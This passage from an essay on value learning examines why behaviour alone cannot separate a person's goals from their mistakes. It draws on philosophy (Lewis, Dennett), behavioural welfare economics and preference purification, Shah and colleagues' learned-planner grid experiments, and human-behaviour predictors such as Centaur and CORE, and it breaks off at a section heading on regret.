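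The objection also differs from the gap between "is" and "ought", although Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of that gap, with the reward function as the "ought". "The smoker wants to quit" is on its face a description of the smoker, and someone could accept it and still deny that anybody ought to help. Stipulating that a machine ought to give people whatever they want would not answer the objection, since the machine would still have to find out what they want. Both arguments need a premise that observation does not supply, but in the circularity objection it is an open question whether that premise is a value judgement or a fact that behaviour does not show.

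### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In a survey from the early 1990s, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope neglect and count it as a bias, but it is a bias only if the respondents want to save as many birds as possible.

If people who offer about $80 to save birds care how many survive, they probably pictured one bird soaked in oil, based their offer on how that image made them feel, and ignored the number. They may instead want the satisfaction of having helped, which is worth about $80 to them however many birds survive, in which case they answered sensibly. Under either account, we would expect them to offer about $80 for two million birds too.

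If the respondents want satisfaction, their answers are a good measure of what it is worth to them, but if they want birds saved, the same answers show almost nothing about how much they value a bird. To know which account correctly separates goals from errors, researchers must first decide what the respondents care about, and more surveys of the same kind would not help them decide. The decision would matter to an assistant that has $80 of someone's money to donate and can choose between a charity that saves 20 birds and sends a moving letter of thanks and one that saves 200 and sends nothing. The assistant should choose the second charity if the donor wants birds saved, and perhaps the first if the donor wants to feel helpful.

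Many people feel sure that the donor wants the birds saved. They may be right, but their confidence doesn't come from the survey answers.

### Karl's beliefs and desires

Philosophers worked on a more general version of this problem long before inverse reinforcement learning existed. Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Davidson's problem, which Lewis treats as part of this one, starts from the sentences a speaker believes. We have to assign beliefs and desires together because a change in one can make up for a change in the other. If Karl opens an umbrella under a clear sky, he may expect rain or he may dislike the sun.

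Lewis proposes several principles for a good interpretation. Under his principle of charity, we should represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to by our standards. In a more careful version, Karl should at least approximately share our basic values and our way of learning from evidence, but his circumstances may have led him into errors we would have made in his place, and his upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel. Under the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and ideally his action should have the highest expected utility.

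The two principles conflict in the case of the birds. An interpreter who cares about birds thinks that people ought to want as many saved as possible, so charity favours ascribing that desire. Rationalization favours ascribing the desire for satisfaction, because that desire makes the answers reasonable. Lewis asks only that an interpretation satisfy the principles more or less, so the interpreter has to decide how much irrationality to accept in order to ascribe the more admirable desire, which amounts to choosing a human model.

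Lewis takes the principles from a common-sense theory of persons, not from Karl's behaviour. The theory is a mass of platitudes that he thinks implicitly defines the words "belief" and "desire". Whatever in Karl roughly fits the platitudes counts as his beliefs and desires. It is still an empirical claim that nearly all people have something that fits.

The philosopher Adrian Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that, on one reading, any behaviour of Karl's would trivially confirm both principles, so they add nothing to our understanding of him. This criticism is fair for rationalization on its own, since an interpreter can always invent a desire that makes an action reasonable. Charity limits what the interpreter may invent, ruling out, for example, a pedestrian who looks both ways because they want to be run over. But it helps much less with the birds,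 because most of us recognise both desires in ourselves.

Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) calls his original problem "unduly individualistic", since an interpreter can also look at others of Karl's kind. Comparing Karl with other people helps if he is unusual, but it does not show whether a tendency that nearly everyone shares is a taste or a mistake.

Daniel Dennett asks what attributing beliefs and desires is for. His "intentional stance" is the practice of predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, and he holds that such attributions can pick out real patterns in behaviour. In *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), Jones and Brown study the same series of data. Jones finds a simple pattern with a lot of noise. Brown finds some order in what Jones dismisses as noise, and so has a lower error rate, perhaps 5%, but has to work harder for each prediction.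 They bet on what comes next, and both get rich. Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling one right and the other wrong. He contrasts this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are real only if the brain contains a clean version of the pattern, with the noise added on top.

Dennett's Jones and Brown resemble two observers who disagree about which of the woman's dessert choices were mistakes. But Jones and Brown only want to predict, so their winnings are a fair test of both patterns. An assistant that has to serve dessert can't accept both models the way Dennett accepts both patterns, because models that predict the woman's choices equally well can recommend different desserts.

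### Suspect choices

Economists face the problem whenever they ask whether a policy makes people better off. They traditionally treated choices as the measure of well-being, which works badly if people make systematic mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, still use choice as the measure but don't try to infer the goals behind it. Roughly, they rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If a woman chooses fruit a day ahead but cake at the counter, their rule ranks neither above the other.

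To settle more cases, Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding "suspect" choices, in which evidence other than choice, such as a brain scan or a simple test of knowledge, indicates that the person misunderstood the options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left and step in front of traffic coming from the right, although they know which side people drive on. They define a mistake as a choice made in suspect conditions that the person's choices in sound conditions contradict.

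The proposal does not seem to break the circle. A scientist can detect that someone overlooked something without knowing what the person wants, but not whether overlooking it was a failure. The visitors also fail to notice the colour of the cars, and nobody calls that a failure. Bernheim and Rangel describe the visitors as inattentive to "pertinent" information, and what is pertinent depends on what someone is trying to do. Suppose a test showed that people in the bird survey hardly noticed whether the number had three zeros or five. The number would be pertinent if they wanted to save birds, but not if they wanted to feel helpful.

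Bernheim and Rangel say that choice patterns alone cannot resolve which of the woman's choices should count. Some people would trust the order placed a day ahead, because she was out of reach of temptation, while others would trust the choice at the counter, because only then could she fully appreciate the cake. Asking her to choose between them would only produce another choice, and anyone who deferred to it would need a further choice to justify doing so. She would also have to make it in advance, so it could not show impartially whether choices made in advance deserve more trust. Keeping only the choices that are consistent with one another doesn't work either without a rule about how many to keep, since any single choice is consistent with itself.

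### Revealed mistakes

Even the assumption that people are perfectly rational does not let an economist read well-being from choices. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, point out that people may care about which options they have as well as which one they take. For example, someone who always gives when a collector asks may enjoy giving, or may give only to avoid guilt and wish that nobody had asked. With made-up numbers:

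| | Nobody asks | Asked, and gives | Asked, and refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys giving | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Gives from guilt | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Both people give whenever asked, but an assistant that screens their visitors should let the collector in only for the first. Watching whether they avoid the collector might not help the assistant tell them apart, because avoiding him could cause just as much guilt. Kőszegi and Rabin report a theorem, which they call mathematically trivial, that any behaviour is consistent with rational choice, whatever one claims about which situations are good for the person. Armstrong and Mindermann later showed that any reward fits any behaviour if the human model is free to vary. Kőszegi and Rabin's result holds even when the model is fixed at perfect rationality, provided rewards can depend on the options not taken.

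They conclude that economists have always relied on assumptions that choices cannot test, and that the sensible course is to pick good ones. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, show how much a single good assumption can achieve. They consider someone who watches a fair coin and then bets on the next flip. To measure how likely this person thinks tails is, an experimenter offers a choice between a chance 1 − r of winning $1 if the coin lands tails and a chance r of winning $1 if it lands heads. Someone who gives tails a probability p is indifferent when

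p(1 − r) = (1 − p)r

which is true exactly when r = p. The value of r at which the person switches bets is therefore their belief about tails. Suppose it is 0.5 before any flips, 0.55 after six heads in a row and 0.45 after six tails. The natural explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of heads, tails is due.

Knowing about this mistake makes other choices informative. Suppose that after six heads the person would rather have blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads than the other way round. Writing b and h for the values of the berries, this means that

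0.55b + 0.45h > 0.45b + 0.55h

so 0.10(b − h) is positive, and the person prefers blueberries. An observer who assumed that they knew the coin was fair would expect indifference between the two arrangements, whatever their taste in berries.

The bets alone do not prove that the person is mistaken. They might simply enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads, in which case we could learn nothing about berries from their choice of berries. Kőszegi and Rabin rule this out by assuming that how much someone wants money doesn't depend on a coin flip. This is an assumption about what the person wants, so the argument is still circular in a sense, but hardly anyone would dispute the assumption.

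### The rational agent inside the shell

Most assumptions about what people want are less safe than that one. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a 1990 experiment in which students put a value on a coffee mug. The median value was $3.12 among students who chose between the mug and money, and $7.12 among students who first received the mug and then considered selling it. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, so the valuations seem inconsistent. But the inconsistency does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

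Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would have chosen without such distortions. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification and defends a version of it, although Infante and colleagues acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that he doesn't fully endorse the economists' approach. The paper argues that purification treats each person as a perfectly rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that only interferes with the agent's choices. Infante and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such an agent.

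"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" tests whether removing a person's errors would reveal a hidden preference. It describes an ordinary man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. His double, SuperReasoner, has the same feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be, but there may be no correct formula for weighing health against enjoyment. If his reasoning leaves the question open, he makes no mistake by following his inclination, which, like Joe's, is to take the dessert at the front. Removing all of Joe's errors would then reveal no hidden preference, because he has none.

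Infante and colleagues also criticise a method that three health economists, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, proposed in 2001 for doctors who must decide on a patient's behalf. The method estimates how far the patient's answers about risky treatments depart from standard decision theory, attributes part of the departure to distorted probabilities, and replaces these with the correct ones. Infante and colleagues question whether the patient has made an error, since someone who has just read that an outcome has a 1% chance will say, if asked, that its chance is 1%. People may choose as if they had a false belief without having one. The gambler's bets are different because they rest on a belief that an experimenter can compare with the coin. The bird survey is closer to the patient's case, since the respondents know that 200,000 is more than 2,000.

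*The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that defenders of purification can do without the inner agent by relying on structural rather than procedural rationality. On this account, the economist looks for a consistent set of attitudes for the person as a whole. This answers the charge of bad psychology but leaves open which of several consistent sets to pick. A survey, *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, finds that approaches differ mainly in the axiom they use to infer what people really prefer. Some assume that real preferences don't depend on context, and others rely on consumer sovereignty, the authority of people's own choices. For the mug, the first assumption implies that at least one of the prices is wrong, while the second gives a reason to respect both.

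### Adjusting the model and the verdicts together

One reply to the objection is that the circle exists but is not vicious. Philosophers often justify general principles by checking them against judgements about particular cases, and justify those judgements by the principles, revising whichever seems less secure when the two conflict. John Rawls called the stable result reflective equilibrium. A human model and judgements about which actions were mistakes might support each other in the same way.

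Mutual adjustment achieves nothing if behaviour is the only input. In the cake example with β = 1, let d be the true difference in reward between cake and fruit, and t the strength of the temptation. The observed choices require only that

d + t = 2.20

An algorithm could start with a guess at t, infer d, use d to re-estimate t, and repeat. Starting with t = 0, it finds d = 2.20 and then t = 0 again, and starting with t = 3, it finds d = −0.80 and then t = 3 again. The circle is vicious because the algorithm always returns the t it started with, so agreement between the model and the reward is no evidence for either.

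Reflective equilibrium has more to work with, because people have opinions about their own choices. Infante and colleagues discuss how the statistician Leonard Savage dealt with the Allais paradox, which had caught him out. In one situation he preferred a certain $500,000 (gamble 1) to gamble 2, which offered a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In another he preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million (gamble 4) to an 11% chance of $500,000 (gamble 3). Together, these preferences violated his own theory of rational choice. He then rewrote the gambles as prizes for a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

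| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | $2.5 million | 0 |

Within each situation, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage takes, so he decided that only the first eleven tickets should matter. On those tickets, gambles 1 and 3 are identical, and so are gambles 2 and 4. He asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for ten-to-one odds in favor of winning $2.5 million. He found that he would not, so he switched to gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

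Some evidence suggests that other people respond similarly. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid people to report which principles of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a principle they had endorsed, the researchers let them reconsider. Many revised their choices to fit the principle. These people did more than fit a theory to their behaviour, because they could have dropped the principle and kept the choice.

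However, the process may have more than one possible end point. Infante and colleagues note that Savage resolved the conflict by consulting a third choice, about which he felt more confident, and that nothing shows this was the only correct way to resolve it. Similarly, a respondent who sees all three bird questions side by side may decide that she should have offered far more for 200,000 birds. Another may decide that the $80 was for contributing her share, and stand by it. Each has reached a consistent position that she endorses.

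This reply suggests that someone choosing a human model start with several, show people what each implies about particular choices, and revise both the models and the verdicts in response to their reactions. If the revisions reach the same result from every starting model, the initial choice did no harm. If they don't, the remaining disagreements show which conclusions still depend on the starting model.

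### If there is a fact about what people want

A realist holds that people want certain things whether or not anyone can infer them. Kőszegi and Rabin interpret beliefs and utility as real mental states and experiences, not just as a convenient summary of behaviour. Lewis assumes that two physically identical people could not want different things, so the physical facts determine a person's desires as far as anything does.

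If realists are right, the fourth premise is true but less damaging. Two planner-reward pairs that predict the same behaviour may still have different implications for what happens in the brain or how someone feels afterwards, and better evidence could decide between them. The third premise also looks too strong. The gambler's example shows that an observer can identify a mistake without knowing the whole reward. The observer could infer a false belief from one secure piece of the reward, the desire for money, and then use that belief to infer a taste for blueberries that nobody had assumed.

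Where secure pieces exist, this is the best answer to the objection. Infante and colleagues, who otherwise oppose talk of hidden preferences, accept one such case. When energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has presumably made a mistake. The tariffs can be ranked by price without relying on the customer's judgement, but no such independent ranking exists for mugs or for cake and fruit.

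Evidence other than choice also needs interpretation. According to Kőszegi and Rabin, psychologists who watch people smile, neuroscientists who scan brains and economists who analyse happiness surveys all rely on something beyond observed choices and the assumption of rationality, just as theorists who consult their own intuitions do. Infante and colleagues add that people's ratings of their own happiness shift with what they happen to be thinking about. Extra evidence therefore doesn't remove the circularity, but it still helps, because a wrong model has more opportunities to conflict with some of the evidence.

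Even Kőszegi and Rabin accept limits to realism. They concede in a footnote that it may be hard to say what a mistake is. They doubt that any data could show whether someone who chose x when y was available would have been happier choosing y from the same options.

A realist should treat a human model as a hypothesis that could be false, however well it predicts. It makes sense to divide one's confidence among several models and look for evidence that could distinguish them, such as people's regrets or their behaviour in altered circumstances. It also makes sense to start with cases where part of the reward is undisputed, and to be less confident when applying the model to questions like the one about the birds.

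### If the model partly makes the answer

Constructivists about wants deny that there is always a fact about where the line falls between a person's goals and their errors. On their view, an observer who chooses a human model helps to draw that line. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a similar philosophical tradition, which holds that there can never be a single correct way to determine what a person means and believes.

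Infante and colleagues offer a modest version, which they call regularisation. An economist who maps unemployment may need to list one home address for every job seeker, although some have two homes and others have none. The economist assigns addresses by a more or less arbitrary rule, without claiming to have discovered where these people really live. To reach a decision about an unconscious patient, a doctor could likewise fit consistent preferences to the patient's inconsistent survey answers, without claiming that the patient had those preferences all along.

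Constructivism is implausible as an account of everything people want, because it would make the pedestrian's wish to stay alive a matter of convention and leave nothing wrong with the opposite convention. SuperReasoner's indecision supports a narrower conclusion. He cannot rank cake and fruit because he has no further reasons to decide between them, but he could easily rank either above gravel. It is plausible that people have definite wants about many things and none about others, and that a human model which always returns a complete reward function fills the gaps with its own assumptions.

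Even where the line between goal and error is a convention, the model can still be wrong about the process behind the behaviour. In the temptation example, the observer may be free to decide whether the extra 3 belongs to the woman's reward, but whether it disappears when the cake is out of sight is a fact about her.

A constructivist has to defend a choice of model much as one defends a rule, by appealing to its purpose and to whether the people it affects would accept it, rather than as a discovery. Infante and colleagues suggest thinking of citizens as the principals and public decision-makers as their agents. Citizens who know that their choices depend on context may still want their agents to respect those choices. On this approach, the cake-buyer could tell her assistant to follow whatever she picks at the counter, or to hold her to yesterday's order, and neither instruction would need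 to match a hidden preference. If she has given no instruction, a cautious default is Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which leaves conflicting choices unranked, so the assistant would put out both desserts. An assistant that serves only fruit because its model classifies cake as a temptation is applying its designer's opinion, and the buyer should be able to find that out and change it.

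## Learning the human model from data

A designer who does not want to decide in advance which choices are temptations could try to learn the human model from data, along with the reward. Shah and colleagues, who gave the example of the student and the missed deadline, tested this approach. They accepted that behaviour alone cannot separate a planner from a reward, so they looked for modest assumptions that would make this possible.

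### A planner with adjustable weights

Their method represents the demonstrator's planner as a neural network f with adjustable weights θ. The network takes a description w of the environment and a reward function R, and returns a policy. The aim is to find θ and R such that

f_θ(w, R) ≈ π

where π is the demonstrator's policy. The network is differentiable, which means that an algorithm can calculate how a tiny change in any weight or any reward would alter the policy, and can improve the match in many small steps. If it holds the rewards fixed and adjusts the weights, it learns how the demonstrator plans. If it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the rewards, it infers what the demonstrator wants.

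Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, whose layers imitate repeated use of the Bellman equation on a map. The weights control how value spreads from each square to its neighbours. With different weights, the network can approximate different planners, for example one that underestimates the risk of slipping.

Shah and his colleagues assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. Shah later told Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP that he could not state this assumption formally, because a single planner could contain a separate rule for every map. In practice, the researchers used one neural network for all the maps. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, so this favors simple planners.

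A shared planner still does not rule out the sign-reversed explanation, because the same reversal works on every map. Shah and colleagues therefore wrote two algorithms, each relying on a further assumption.

The known-reward algorithm first trains the network on tasks for which the researchers supply the reward. It then freezes the weights and infers the rewards in the remaining tasks.

The near-optimal algorithm is not given any of the demonstrator's rewards. Before using any data on the demonstrator, it trains the network to imitate an optimal planner in simulated environments. It then uses this network to estimate the demonstrator's rewards, and adjusts the network's weights and the rewards together until they fit the demonstrator's behaviour. Because the network starts close to an optimal planner, small adjustments are more likely to produce a slightly biased planner than one that minimises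 reward.

### Twelve simulated demonstrators

The researchers tested both algorithms on randomly generated 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. The demonstrators could move in four directions or stay put, and a move sometimes slipped sideways. One demonstrator was optimal and five were biased: a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated one, a short-sighted planner, one planner overconfident that its moves would succeed, and another underconfident. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve demonstrators in all.

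Every experiment used 8,000 demonstrations. The known-reward algorithm received the rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. The near-optimal algorithm received all 8,000 without rewards, plus 7,000 simulated examples of optimal planning for its initial training.

The researchers scored an inferred reward function by giving it to a perfect planner and measuring the percentage of the maximum true reward that the planner collected. Shah told Filan that the score depended mainly on finding the square with the highest reward, so mistakes about other squares have fairly little effect on it.

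They compared the learned planners with the same network trained to imitate an optimal or a noisily rational person. They also tried an exact planner, soft value iteration, which solves the Bellman equation directly with a softened maximum. Averaging their results for individual demonstrators gives these percentages:

| Planner used to infer the reward | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
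|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network, learned with neither | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact soft value iteration | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Without known rewards or a near-optimal start, an agent optimizing the inferred rewards earned almost no true reward. Optimizing a randomly picked reward function would also earn about zero, because positive and negative rewards roughly balanced in these grids.

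Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network dwarfs the benefit of learning the biases. Their overall averages seem to show the opposite, since both learned planners beat the exact one by more than 14 points. The conclusion holds only for demonstrators without noise. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98.1%, against 86.9% for the known-reward algorithm and 88.5% for the near-optimal one. (The paper's text gives 86.2% for the latter, but its full results list that figure under a variant that adjusts planner and rewards in turn.)

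An exact planner that assumes optimality should do well on an optimal demonstrator, but it also scored higher than either learned planner on every biased demonstrator without noise, averaging about 95% against 87%. The exact planner did better despite its slightly wrong model of the person because, in these cases, learning the biases gained almost nothing over a network that assumed optimality, while the network's approximations lowered the score by about nine points.

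The ranking reverses when the demonstrators are noisy. The exact planner's average falls to 48.1%, and it scores only 8.7% on the demonstrator who is noisy but otherwise unbiased. Shah and colleagues do not explain this drop. The exact planner does well and badly on nearly the same noisy demonstrators as the network that assumes optimality, which suggests that it allowed too little for random error, like an observer who sets β too high. An exact planner with a better-chosen β might have done much better, but the experiment did not include one. The overall average therefore does not show that learned planners beat exact ones in general.

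A fairer test of learning the biases compares the known-reward algorithm with the same network assuming noisy rationality. On the noisy demonstrators, learning the biases raised the average score from 84.8% to 92.5%. Nearly all of this gain came from the two hyperbolic discounters, for whom the score rose from about 76% to 99%. On the other four, the two methods tied at about 89%. The near-optimal algorithm also scored only about 76% on the noisy discounters.

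The researchers also rearranged the walls and checked how well each planner, with its inferred rewards, predicted the demonstrator's moves. The network with neither assumption predicted best for all twelve demonstrators. It predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, while the exact planner predicted only 25.7%, although the exact planner's inferred rewards were by far the best for that demonstrator. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers every method's accuracy but doesn't explain this reversal. Choosing a method by its predictions would therefore have meant choosing the network with neither assumption, which learned nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

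### Whether the circle is broken or moved

If an observer knows the reward in some tasks, it can identify a person's mistakes in those tasks without first inferring the goal. In the cake example, the woman's choices implied only that d + t = 2.20, where d is her real preference for cake over fruit and t is the strength of temptation. An independent estimate of t would determine d. Suppose she plays a game in which pressing a picture of cake earns exactly as much money as pressing a picture of fruit, and she presses the cake 95% of the time. If β is 1 and she cares only about the money, t is ln 19, or about 2.94. Then d is about −0.75, so she prefers fruit.

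This calculation assumes that a real cake tempts her as much as a picture does. If the pull of the real cake is only 1, then d is 1.20 and she prefers cake after all. Her dessert choices fit both values. The known-reward algorithm therefore replaces the missing human model with the assumptions that the researchers have the known rewards right and that the person's biases carry over to tasks where the reward is unknown. Shah and colleagues made both assumptions true by writing the demonstrators themselves. With real people, researchers can infer biases from tasks where the goal is beyond dispute, but it remains uncertain whether those biases carry over to other tasks.

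Filan mentions that paying people in lottery tickets can make known rewards more precise. A second thousand dollars is usually worth less to someone than the first, but according to expected utility theory, a second ticket that doubles the chance of the prize is worth exactly as much as the first. However, the method assumes that people value chances in proportion to their probability, and the common answers to the Allais gambles violate that assumption. The experimenter would still have to assume a small part of the human model to measure the rest.

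The near-optimal algorithm starts from the usual assumption that the human is roughly rational and lets the data modify it. Filan pointed out that how far the data can modify it depends on settings such as the length of training and the size of each adjustment. He suggested penalising the network for moving away from the optimal planner, and Shah agreed that this would be easier to control. With either method, someone still has to decide how much incompetence the model should allow for.

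In the cake example, a near-optimal start would not help. The algorithm would begin with t = 0, infer that d is 2.20, and fit the data perfectly, so changing the planner could not improve the fit. It can do better in the grids because thousands of maps share one planner and the rewards attach to squares, not to moves. A biased route may then be hard to explain as the best way to collect any set of rewards, and the algorithm changes the planner to correct the poor fit. Data can correct the starting assumption only where reading a mistake as a preference would imply a strange preference.

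By the time of the interview, Shah mostly agreed that noisy rationality was a reasonable default, though he still expected it to make people's systematic errors look like preferences.

### Predicting millions of choices

Neural networks and behavioural datasets have both grown much larger since 2019. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata et al., 2025) further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in ordinary language, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average error corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of roughly 64%, against 57% for the specialised models. It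 also predicted choices well when a familiar task had a new cover story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships.

A human model has to show how behaviour depends on goals, so it matters whether Centaur uses the goals that the experiments state. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the instructions of four experiments, including one that asks participants to learn which kinds of tree grow best in each of two gardens. Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four when they deleted the instructions, and also when they replaced them with an instruction always to answer "J". When they left only the record of past choices, it outperformed the specialised models on two of the four. Its predictions got worse under all three changes, but Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not really understand the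 task.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test and reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and removed different kinds of information from 27 experiments. With the instructions deleted, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what participants saw and earned with phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than chance. The models therefore use the content of an experiment, but rely surprisingly little on the sentences that state its goal. Feedback about points may reveal the goal anyway. But predictions that barely change when the stated goal is removed are weak evidence about how people would act if they wanted something else.

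Predicting someone's next choice from their earlier ones is also easier than producing realistic behaviour from scratch, as a planner must. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate the difference with a game in which one option is rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap after fifty rounds. A rule that mostly repeats the person's last choice predicts nearly every round correctly, because when the person notices the swap and changes options, the rule copies the change. When the rule plays by itself, it tends to stay with the first option. Centaur, playing by itself, adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs did not adapt at all.

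The evidence on this point conflicts for another gambling task, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing by itself, earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur chose the better option and found that the number of rounds left did not affect its choices the way it affects people's.

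In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) built a newer, more interpretable model called CORE from established psychological principles, including associative memory, forgetting and learning from prediction errors. CORE has about a hundred-thousandth as many parameters as Centaur. They trained it on 7 million choices and found that it predicted new participants better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, though Centaur was trained on an earlier collection of experiments, which may have put it at a disadvantage. In simulations, CORE also reproduced 50 of the 67 behavioural effects they tested. It missed some effects that matter for inferring preferences, such as how an inferior third option influences which product shoppers choose.

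CORE comes closer than Centaur to explaining how people arrive at their choices. It turns the text of an experiment into probabilities of pressing each button, but none of its components represents what the participant wants. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes Centaur as a step towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". For value learning, the missing part is the reward. Even a perfect Centaur or CORE would give an observer only the person's complete policy, which the impossibility theorem assumes the observer already has.

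### Simulated people who are too rational

General-purpose language models look more promising in one respect, because a user can ask them what somebody wants as well as what that person will do. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict people's choices in nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to what the human participants had done.

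The models in that study date from 2024, but later work mostly reaches similar conclusions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that simulated participants in business experiments showed biases in the same direction as people's but made decisions closer to the optimum. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that training a raw language model to be an assistant consistently makes its behaviour less human-like. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results for economic and financial decisions. Larger and more advanced models were more human-like in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

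*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) proposes that people's choices in strategic games consist of a rational baseline plus a human correction, and that language models compute only the baseline. An observer who used a language model as the human model would tend to read mistakes as preferences, much as one who assumed rationality would. The paper concludes that language models are reliable substitutes for people only where the correction is small, but in those cases an observer hardly needs a better human model than rationality.

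Liu and colleagues found much closer agreement with people when they asked the models to infer preferences. They used 47 choices from an earlier psychology experiment, in which someone picks one group of sweets over others. For example, taking one sweet over two others together suggests a stronger liking for it than taking it when there is no alternative. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices by how much liking they revealed correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation with people was 0.87, compared with 0.74 for the best-matching rational model. GPT-4o therefore seems to have learned some of the ways people's interpretations depart from the rational calculation.

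### What better predictors could add

Agreement about how to interpret behaviour is closer to what the impossibility theorem shows is missing. The theorem leaves room for normative assumptions, and a language model may have learned many widely shared ones from human writing. An assistant could use them without a designer having to list them all. The evidence is still narrow, because nothing about the choices of sweets suggests that anyone made a mistake. A harder test would use cases like the smoker or the tempted cake-buyer, where an interpreter has to discount some of the behaviour. Even perfect agreement there would show only that the model interprets people as other people do. Liu and colleagues note that people also expect one another to be more rational than they are, so a machine that learned from people how to interpret behaviour could make the same error.

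Accurate predictors can also help separate random errors from patterned ones. Oh and Gobet recommend using their models to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable. If a human model falls short of that limit, some of what it treats as noise must have a pattern. Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way in an experiment where people chose between two products using four expert ratings. They began with a rule generated by a language model, which said that people count the positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, and in all of them people had sided with a better expert against the majority. A revised rule that blends the two strategies fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. This method could reveal biases that nobody has listed, but it would not show whether a newly found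 pattern was a bias or a preference.

The experiments behind these predictors may be more useful for value learning than the predictors themselves. Many of them pay people or award points for doing well, so they provide far more data with roughly known rewards than Shah and colleagues had available in 2019. Training a planner on this data would apply a version of the known-reward algorithm to real people. Its success would again depend on whether biases carry over from one task to another. Oh and Gobet's models performed similarly on new participants in familiar experiments, but they did much worse, and differed far more from one another, on kinds of experiments they had not trained on. Neither Psych-101 nor its larger successor, Psych-201, links the same person's data across experiments, so these collections cannot show whether someone who is impatient in a paid game is impatient in the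 same way elsewhere.

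## Using reports, regret and second-order preferences

In a paid experiment, there is little doubt about the goal because the experimenter sets it. In ordinary life, people indicate their goals when they comment on their own conduct. The smoker tells a friend, "I wish I could stop," and the cake-buyer may scold herself on the way home. Armstrong responded to the impossibility theorem by openly admitting that a machine needs normative assumptions and taking them from comments like these.

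In his sense, an assumption is normative if it favours one planner-reward pair over another that produces exactly the same policy. The machine cannot tell such pairs apart by observation, so it must either start with different prior odds on them or make an extra update at certain moments. For example, it could raise the odds that an action was a mistake when the person says they regret it. The two methods are equivalent in principle, though one may be much easier to compute.

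### What regret can rule out

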